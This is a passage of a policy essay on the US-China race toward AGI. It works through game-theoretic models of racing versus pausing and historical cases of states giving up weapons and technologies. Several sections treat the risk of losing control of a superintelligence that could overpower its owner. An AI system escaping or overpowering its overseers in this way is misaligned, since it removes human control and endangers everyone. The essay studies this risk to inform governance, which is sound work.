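Abraham and colleagues at RAND fit both games into one model. Two identical countries choose at the same time between developing AGI at a normal pace and hurrying, which means spending less effort on reducing risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country hurries, the other still has a chance x of coming first. If either hurries, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

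Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, a careful country has a one-in-four chance of beating a hurried one, and the shared cost is 10. Each cell gives the American result and then the Chinese one:

| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US hurries** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States does better by hurrying whether China is careful (70 instead of 60) or hurries (50 instead of 30). The same is true for China, so both hurry and get 50, although both could have had 60 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does continue no matter what the other does.

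Now raise the shared cost from 10 to 30 and leave everything else as it was:

| | China is careful | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US hurries** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The United States still does better by hurrying if China hurries, but it does better by being careful if China is careful. This is called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, although any of them may run off after a hare. The outcome is stable if both countries are careful or if both hurry. Both prefer the outcome in which both are careful, but each has to trust the other to be careful.

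The dividing line between the two games is the gain from hurrying, before subtracting the shared cost:

Gain from hurrying = (0.5 − x) × (A − B) = 0.25 × 80 = 20

If the shared cost is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 20, they are in a stag hunt. The same numbers show how much trust a stag hunt requires:

Confidence needed that the rival will be careful = gain from hurrying ÷ shared cost

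With a cost of 30, a country should be careful if it is at least 67 per cent sure that the other will be careful too. With a cost of 100, it needs to be only 20 per cent sure. With a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises do not help because the country would have to be 200 per cent sure, which is impossible.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep accelerating unless they share an understanding of the risks and can check on each other. In their model, neither country gains by being careful alone, because if one accelerates, both suffer the full harm. This assumption seems too strong, since two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one. They acknowledge that changing it could result in a different game.

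They also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so one can punish the other's cheating by hurrying from then on. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round and the countries benefit equally from ordinary AI whatever they choose. A country that cheats gets one round's head start, worth 5 per cent of 20, or 1, but loses 10 whenever AGI finally arrives. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off, even if the other country takes 13 rounds to notice.

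However, if AGI had an even chance of arriving in the next round, one round's head start would be worth 10, and the reason to keep the agreement would disappear. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep while AGI seems far away, which is also when leaders are least likely to think they need one. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a game model to risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

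### Cutting corners

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), explains why rivals might take risks that none would choose alone. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

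A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that skill also varies between 0 and 1. Once no team can do better by changing its own safety level, these are the chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
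|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less hostility between teams greatly reduces the danger, and adding more teams increases it in these cases. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. American and Chinese developers constantly publish test scores, so they are probably nearer to the right-hand side of the table.

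This seems to conflict with the advice from Abraham and colleagues that countries should share more information, but the effect depends on what they share. A race can become more dangerous when a country learns that its rival is catching up, but evidence that the rival is keeping its word can end the race. Ideally, inspectors would reveal whether a country was complying without revealing how good its AI was.

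The model offers little evidence about abandonment itself because its teams cannot drop out. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than the victory of a hated rival. If human extinction is much worse than losing to China or the United States, the teams take more risks than sensible governments would.

### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, as people who want to race do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, know about this advantage and care most about survival. They do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should want to avoid a race, for three reasons.

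A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the AI project before it was finished. A state could escape this danger only if its rival did not understand what was happening, could not find out about the project or expected to win the race. The state could also lose control of the system, which could presumably defeat its owner's armed forces if it could defeat another superpower's. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government, so American democracy might end even if the United States won the race.

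Katzke and Futerman describe the rivalry as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone should get 2 and the one left behind 0, although their printed table reverses these figures. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, which is why they think inspections would not need to be close to perfect. But they chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and a state that values winning more would need to be more confident that its rival will hold back.

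Even a careful government might finish a superintelligence that it could lose control of, if it feared that a rival would otherwise build one. Suppose the United States is close to finishing and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build a superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Stopping therefore looks twice as risky as going ahead, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

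Katzke and Futerman do not expect states to give up AI in general. Military and civilian AI look much the same and are spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would see many other secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman say this problem is why arms control is rare. Superintelligence might be an exception, because it would need the largest data centres and no country's economy depends on it yet. This distinction is useful but hard to apply, because companies would probably reach superintelligence by improving the general models that their customers already use.

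### When pausing would pay

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before a self-interested state preferred to pause. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Two states each choose to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Five numbers determine the result:

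- **Safety (s)** is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster.
- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the leader's head start, which is 0 for equal rivals.
- **Uncertainty (σ)** determines how much luck matters. When it is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.
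- **The winner's advantage (W)** is between 0 and 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely.
- **The cost of disaster (C)** falls on both states, whichever of them caused it. Each gets −C.

If W is 1, the loser of a safe race gets nothing. A C of 2 then means that the gap between defeat and disaster is twice the gap between victory and defeat. A leader who thought defeat was as bad as extinction would set C to 0.

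Racing gives a state a boost, B, over a rival that pauses:

B = (1 − s) ÷ σ

Let L be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. For the leader, L is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Δ/σ)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and for the laggard it is 1 minus that. A state should pause in these two situations:

If its rival pauses: C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × L − 1

If its rival races: C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (eᴮ − 1) × L − 1

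Take equal rivals, with s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. B is 0.15 ÷ 0.1, or 1.5, and L is 0.5:

If its rival pauses: C ≥ (1 ÷ 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.6

If its rival races: C ≥ (0.85 ÷ 0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.9

Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of those wins end in disaster. When C is 1.6, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.6), or about 0.5, the same as pausing. The second threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone wins only 18 per cent of the time. The rival wins the other 82 per cent, and the state's caution does nothing to prevent a disaster in those cases.

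So equal rivals both race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a stag hunt, where each should pause only if it is confident enough that the other will. The confidence required falls quickly as C rises, from 79 per cent when C is 2 to 20 per cent when C is 5.

Changing the other numbers gives these thresholds:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses: C at least | Pause if the rival races: C at least |
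|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, more luck (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Laggard, with a gap of 0.3 | 3.9 | 17.8 |

A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. Abiri argues that leads in AI do not last, citing figures from 2025 that show the gap between American and Chinese systems shrinking from nine to two per cent in 13 months. If so, the prize, W, should be small. But American developers were still six to nine months ahead in late 2026, so the lead has lasted longer than those figures suggested.

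The last two rows of the table describe unequal rivals. A gap of 0.3 is twice the advantage that racing brings. The present American lead would be about that large if, for example, racing gained a country three or four months on its rival. The leader's thresholds are negative, so it pauses whatever the laggard does, even if it thinks disaster is no worse than defeat. It is likely to win without racing, so it has little reason to risk disaster.

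If the leader pauses, however, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent. If C is 2, that gain is worth the risk, so the leader pauses and the laggard races.

### How far to trust the model

If the United States is the leader and China the laggard, the model predicts roughly the opposite of what has happened. American companies are racing to build AGI, while the Chinese government shows little sign of doing the same.

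One likely reason is that the model treats each country as a single decision-maker, whereas American companies are also racing one another. Roussel and colleagues add that a president who faces an election within four years may prefer a quick success to a safer long-term policy. They expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

The states also choose only once. Real governments could pause for three months, watch what their rival did and then decide again. That should make a first step easier, because a mistake would do less harm. But a government might pause while the danger was remote and start racing when it thought it could win.

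Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk by judgement after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction in those surveys was often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome that bad. These estimates do not measure how much danger racing adds to AI that someone would build anyway. The model also assumes that a state that pauses faces no risk from its own system, which nobody can guarantee.

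Another problem is that the model covers delay rather than abandonment. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, but more safely. Even σ, which Roussel and colleagues describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, affects only who wins. A government that would accept a delay on these terms might refuse to give up superintelligence altogether. The model also ends when one state wins, although the loser might then build a dangerous system of its own.

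The model is still useful for showing what people disagree about. Those who say that rivals must race are assuming that C is low, that the risk is small or that trust is impossible, and they should say which.

### If leaders doubt the danger

Roussel and colleagues think that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. But most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns Western researchers and voters. Rendall and colleagues report that Donald Trump has since proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Heads of government decide whether to race, and they may not share scientists' fears.

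If leaders put the risk from racing at 5 per cent instead of 15 but still expect the same gain in speed, the thresholds for equal rivals rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to 6.8 and 32.1. If the risk is lower because racing countries actually cut fewer corners, they also gain less speed, and the thresholds are 2.9 and 5.2.

A race can start even if only one government doubts the risk. Suppose that C is 3 for both governments, and that Beijing puts the risk at 15 per cent and Washington at 5 per cent. Beijing would pause if Washington did, but Washington would race even if Beijing paused, so Beijing would race too. Doubt can also stop a clear leader from pausing when the laggard races, as it does with a gap of 0.3, a C of 2 and a risk of 5 per cent.

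*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to real abandonment, because in its model nobody builds superintelligence if both sides stop. That outcome is worth 0. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when disaster seems unlikely and a stag hunt when it seems likely enough. The dividing line depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is:

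Risk at the dividing line = value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and that Xi Jinping has mentioned the loss of control over AI in a speech. But neither Amodei nor Musk has the authority to sign a treaty, and Xi's mention of the risk does not show how likely he thinks it is.

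If the risk of disaster is low enough, leaders would not even want an agreement. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −0.5 and disaster −9, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both build. Above a 10 per cent risk of disaster, both governments would prefer to stop if they could trust each other. Between about 3 and 10 per cent, they would be better off if both stopped, but each would be tempted to cheat. Below about 3 per cent, both would rather race than see superintelligence abandoned, and even perfect inspections would not change their minds.

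## When states have given up powerful capabilities

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting to see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. A state can therefore abandon a powerful capability even when its rival might keep it. But in 1946 the two countries had failed to agree on giving up the atomic bomb.

In the strict sense used here, a state abandons a capability when it has it or could get it, decides to do without it, and stops both developing and holding it, with no plan to resume. This excludes delays, which are meant to end, and caps, which let the state keep some of the capability. It also excludes bans on use, which let the state keep all of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many governments that joined kept their stocks and reserved the right to retaliate.

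Failing to build a capability is different from giving it up, though the two can be hard to tell apart. The United States, for example, dropped its plans for a nuclear-powered aircraft partly because of the danger and partly because of the cost. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, an essay on technologies that states did not pursue, uses "restraint" more broadly, for any decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it.

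### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed a committee on how to control them. A panel of consultants under David Lilienthal wrote the committee's proposal. The panel saw "no prospect for security" in a treaty that relied only on inspection and similar policing, according to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. It wanted an international authority to control all the facilities and materials needed to make bombs. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's uranium plant was peaceful, because no country could have one.

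Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His main change, as the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains, was to add punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would cut its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the matching international controls were in place.

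Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban the bomb and only then discuss how to verify the ban. Countries would have had three months after ratification to destroy their bombs, according to a declassified American summary in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

Each government asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted foreign control of its atomic industry while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed on inspections. American officials were especially unwilling to give up the bombs first because their army was going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

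According to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

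Papers from Stalin's files, which the historian David Holloway analysed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that a fairer plan would not have worked. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet side looked weak because it seemed to oppose any inspection. Stalin then called for strict international control and approved a proposal for inspection bodies. But he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and it continued throughout the talks. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

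Gromyko's remark leaves some doubt about whether Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did or because he expected them to keep theirs. A private conversation in October 1946 supports the first reading. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspections.

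Other scholars attribute the Baruch Plan's failure more to the plan itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Another, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), also blamed excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Even so, the plan's failure is the strongest historical evidence that rivals will not give up a capability they both think decisive.

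### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had been developing since the Second World War. He ordered the armed forces to destroy their stocks and limited research to defence, such as work on vaccines. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Biological weapons were not much use to the United States. Wind and sunlight made their effects unpredictable, victims took days to fall ill, and an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own troops. American nuclear weapons could already deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap, so they might have helped poorer countries threaten richer ones. A worldwide ban would therefore have improved the relative position of the United States. A government that cares about its power relative to other states can have good reason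 to give up a weapon that others need more.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973 that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no firm evidence until 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to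 Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better, and the convention gave them no way to check.

Still, the United States did not restart its offensive programme when it learned that the Soviet Union had cheated. It had given up the weapons because it had little use for them, and Soviet cheating did not make them more useful. The case therefore disproves the strongest version of the claim, that a state always keeps a capability its rival might keep. It is weaker evidence about capabilities that a government badly wants.

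### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, capped each country's defences against incoming nuclear missiles at two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Two years later, the two countries reduced this to one site each. Both gave up defences covering the whole country, including ones they had not yet built.

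Both governments gave up a defence because they feared how the other would respond to one. A country with a good missile defence might be tempted to attack first and rely on its interceptors to stop the few enemy missiles that survived. Its rival would build more missiles to get past the defence, and because missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, both countries would have spent a great deal without becoming safer.

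The United States went further than the treaty required. Its one site, in North Dakota, cost about $6 billion and became fully operational in October 1975. The next day, the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the army soon shut it down. Congress had decided that 100 interceptors could do little against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow.

Both sides could check compliance by satellite, because missile defence needs huge radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government first claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The cheating had been visible long before the radar could give the Soviet Union any advantage.

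The treaty ended for a different reason. By 2001 George W. Bush no longer regarded Russia as the main danger and wanted to defend the country against smaller powers such as North Korea. He gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by abandoning a separate agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Caps can also expire, as the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia did on 5 February 2026 (*Should Britain go it alone on nukes?*, The Spectator Australia, 2026).

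### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. It had six complete bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991. The country then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in March 1993 de Klerk told parliament that the bombs had existed.

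South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before anyone came to check, so IAEA inspectors had to work out whether it was telling the truth. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, calculated how much weapons-grade uranium it should have produced, and compared that with what the country still had. The amounts were consistent. South Africa kept the uranium, under inspection, so it still had some of what it would need to start again.

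South Africa's nuclear weapons had lost most of their purpose by the time de Klerk's government gave them up. The white minority government had built them while it was isolated and feared Soviet-backed forces in the region, including Cuban troops in Angola. The Cubans were leaving under a 1988 agreement, and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation, and some historians think his government did not want an African National Congress government to inherit the weapons. South Africa had no rival for world leadership that might take advantage of its decision.

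States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to the essay on technological restraint. Several of the states that abandoned programmes, such as South Korea, could rely on American protection instead. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all kept their nuclear weapons.

### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes are called germline edits because the girls could pass them to their children. The technique might eventually prevent inherited diseases, and some people hope or fear that it could produce healthier or more intelligent populations.

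China did not use its lead in editing human embryos. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for treatments that use edited embryos. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it.

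The two main rivals in AI have thus both held back from a technology that could conceivably make a country stronger. But an edited generation would take at least 20 years to grow up, and an unforeseen harm could pass to its descendants. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos screened instead. Many countries still allow laboratory research on edited embryos, so the restraint is closer to a ban on using the technology than to abandoning it. Compliance is also hard to check. He Jiankui worked largely in secret, and the world learned of his experiment partly because he was preparing to publicise it.

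### Technologies that nobody built

The essay on technological restraint argues that people underestimate how often states hold back, because failed arms control leaves a visible arsenal, while a weapon that nobody built may leave only a document in an archive. When people do hear of a case of restraint, they may assume that the technology could never have worked, since otherwise governments would have raced to build it.

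Its examples include Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also abandoned "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Here again, rivals for primacy gave something up, but they had nuclear bombs instead.

The essay makes a good case that restraint happens more often than people remember. It can't show how often governments give up a tempting technology, because nobody has a full list of the ones they considered, including those they built. Some of its examples also weren't very tempting. A bomb as large as Teller's, for instance, would have destroyed far more than any military target. The essay calls itself an initial primer and says that many of its cases need further study.

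AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to deal with the problem of weak temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated three cases so far, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises them:

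- **Solar geoengineering** would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power** is banned in Italy, and safety regulation has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Because companies built fewer plants, they also learned less about how to build them cheaply.
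- **Human challenge trials** deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

In each case, social norms discouraged going ahead. Scientists were especially influential early on. After a journal editor broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also had an incentive to refuse, since the public would blame them for a disaster but give them little credit for a success.

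The main weakness in AI Impacts' evidence, as the group itself points out, is that it is unclear who could have collected the enormous benefits to society. A drug company might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. The cases also involved little fear of a rival. Italy could ban nuclear power without worrying that French reactors would let France dominate it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as another plausible case, but the group has not yet investigated it.

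### How the bomb became hard to give up

Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the paper on the three risks of an AI race, has studied why states have kept the most dangerous weapons. His 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, builds on work by the late Nathan Sears. "Macrosecuritisation" means getting governments to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures.

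*My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall's own summary, gives two reasons why nuclear weapons have survived. The first is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, societies have organised around it and it is hard to remove. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. Later leaders understood the danger much better, but they already depended on nuclear weapons for defence.

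The second reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a president who served for four years would have about a 4 per cent chance of facing a nuclear war. The chance would be 63 per cent over a century and 95 per cent over three centuries. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to later ones, which then face the same choice.

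Rendall does not claim that voters make this calculation. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but few named it as one of their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant, and they felt they could do nothing about it.

South Africa built nuclear bombs and then gave them up, which shows that a state can abandon a powerful capability even after acquiring it. Great-power rivalry seems to make this much harder. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but neither the United States nor Russia has come close to giving up all of its warheads.

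Rendall thinks AI might follow the same path, though he is less sure of this. He doubts the common view that superintelligence is a danger to get through only once, because a system that shared human goals would then be safe. Making AI safe may be a long and messy process, and success may not last. He borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, in which companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one kills everyone. Since nobody knows which rung is the top, one more step can always seem worth the risk.

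A respectable argument supports some of those steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a dangerous technology both by developing it and by waiting. If development cannot be undone, going slowly has extra value because it preserves the option to stop when bad news arrives. But the paper also judges that the 2023 letter calling for a pause now looks premature, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. A rule of stopping whenever a danger is conceivable would have prevented that learning.

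### The conditions that recur

| Case | Rivals for primacy? | How useful it seemed | Substitute | Could others see cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Possibly decisive | None | Only with intrusive controls | No agreement |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Rarely | US stopped, Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence | Yes, until the Soviet collapse | Doubtful against a large attack | Threat of retaliation | Yes, by satellite | Cap for 30 years |
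| South Africa's bombs | No | Little by 1989 | Better relations abroad | Largely, from records | Abandoned |
| Germline editing | US and China are | Promising but distant | Embryo screening | Rarely | Mostly held back |

Usefulness seems to matter most. Every government that gave up a capability either doubted its value or had another way to meet the same need. The ability to detect cheating mattered less to the decision to stop, since Nixon gave up biological weapons with no way to check what the Soviet Union was doing. But it mattered a great deal to whether the other side stopped too.

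In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. They were still rivals when they signed, so rivalry alone does not stop both sides from giving up a weapon. But they kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and thousands of longer-range ones. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

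These five cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't prove a general law. But they give little support to the idea that states must trust each other before they give up powerful capabilities. South Africa acted alone, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty while they deeply distrusted each other.

### How far AI resembles these cases

AI in general fails the most important test, because it is useful and has no obvious substitute. Companies are spending so much on AI because they expect to profit from it, whereas no company could sell anthrax bombs or missile interceptors to the public. The expected profit also distinguishes AI from the civilian technologies that AI Impacts studied, whose benefits were spread so widely that few people could charge for them. *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint* notes that states have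 found it easier to drop a technology when it needed many years of work before it could earn anything, or when a single institution controlled it, and neither is true of AI to the same degree.

The analogy with nuclear weapons has the same problem. Hatz lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about the danger. She argues that the comparison can still help us learn what will not work. On that view, the Baruch Plan is a warning against proposals for a rival to stop while the leader keeps its advantage. China would see this flaw in an American offer to halt all frontier development at today's level, since American developers are ahead.

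States could more plausibly give up superintelligence than AI as a whole, and the closest comparison is with biological weapons. Both might harm the state that owns them. Superintelligence also has a partial substitute, because ordinary AI could provide many of the medical, commercial and military benefits that governments want. But Nixon's advisers told him that biological weapons added little to American strength, whereas Donald Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. As long as leaders believe that, the resemblance to biological weapons won't do much to persuade them to give up superintelligence, even if it is just as dangerous.

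Cheating would be harder to detect than in the missile-defence case. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. But frontier models still need huge data centres, which are hard to hide, although outsiders can't easily tell what the chips are doing. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make even the size of a data centre a poor guide to whether a state is cheating.

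Partial success may also not be enough. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, as AI Impacts fears, one violation would be enough to put everyone at risk.

A scientific taboo like the one that restrained geoengineering and embryo editing would also be hard to establish for AI, which already has a large industry and many researchers who have built their careers on it. A taboo on superintelligence alone might still be possible, because nobody has built it yet. But leading companies in both countries openly say they aim to build it, while few clinics would openly say they aim to produce gene-edited babies.

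States may not be able to do with AI what South Africa did with nuclear weapons, which was to build a capability and later prove that it was gone. Inspectors could compare South Africa's uranium with the plant's records because uranium is a physical material that has to be somewhere. Anyone with access to a trained AI model, however, can copy its weights and leave the original untouched. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that it would be prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted. Governments would instead have to restrict all the hardware that could run the model, which is much harder than restricting the hardware needed to train it.

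If that is right, governments would have to abandon a dangerous model before anyone trained it, which is also when they are least likely to agree. The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that uncertainty makes it especially hard for states to cooperate on a new technology. The problem eases with time, but by then societies have come to depend on the technology. In 1946 governments had already seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that governments may have to make decisions about future technologies without such a demonstration.

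## Limits that rivals can accept while keeping the capability

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. It gave each side a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, and neither had to give up any warheads.

Rivals could agree to limits on AI without giving it up. They could warn each other about accidents, rule out some uses, or slow development together. Each of these would reduce their power by a different amount.

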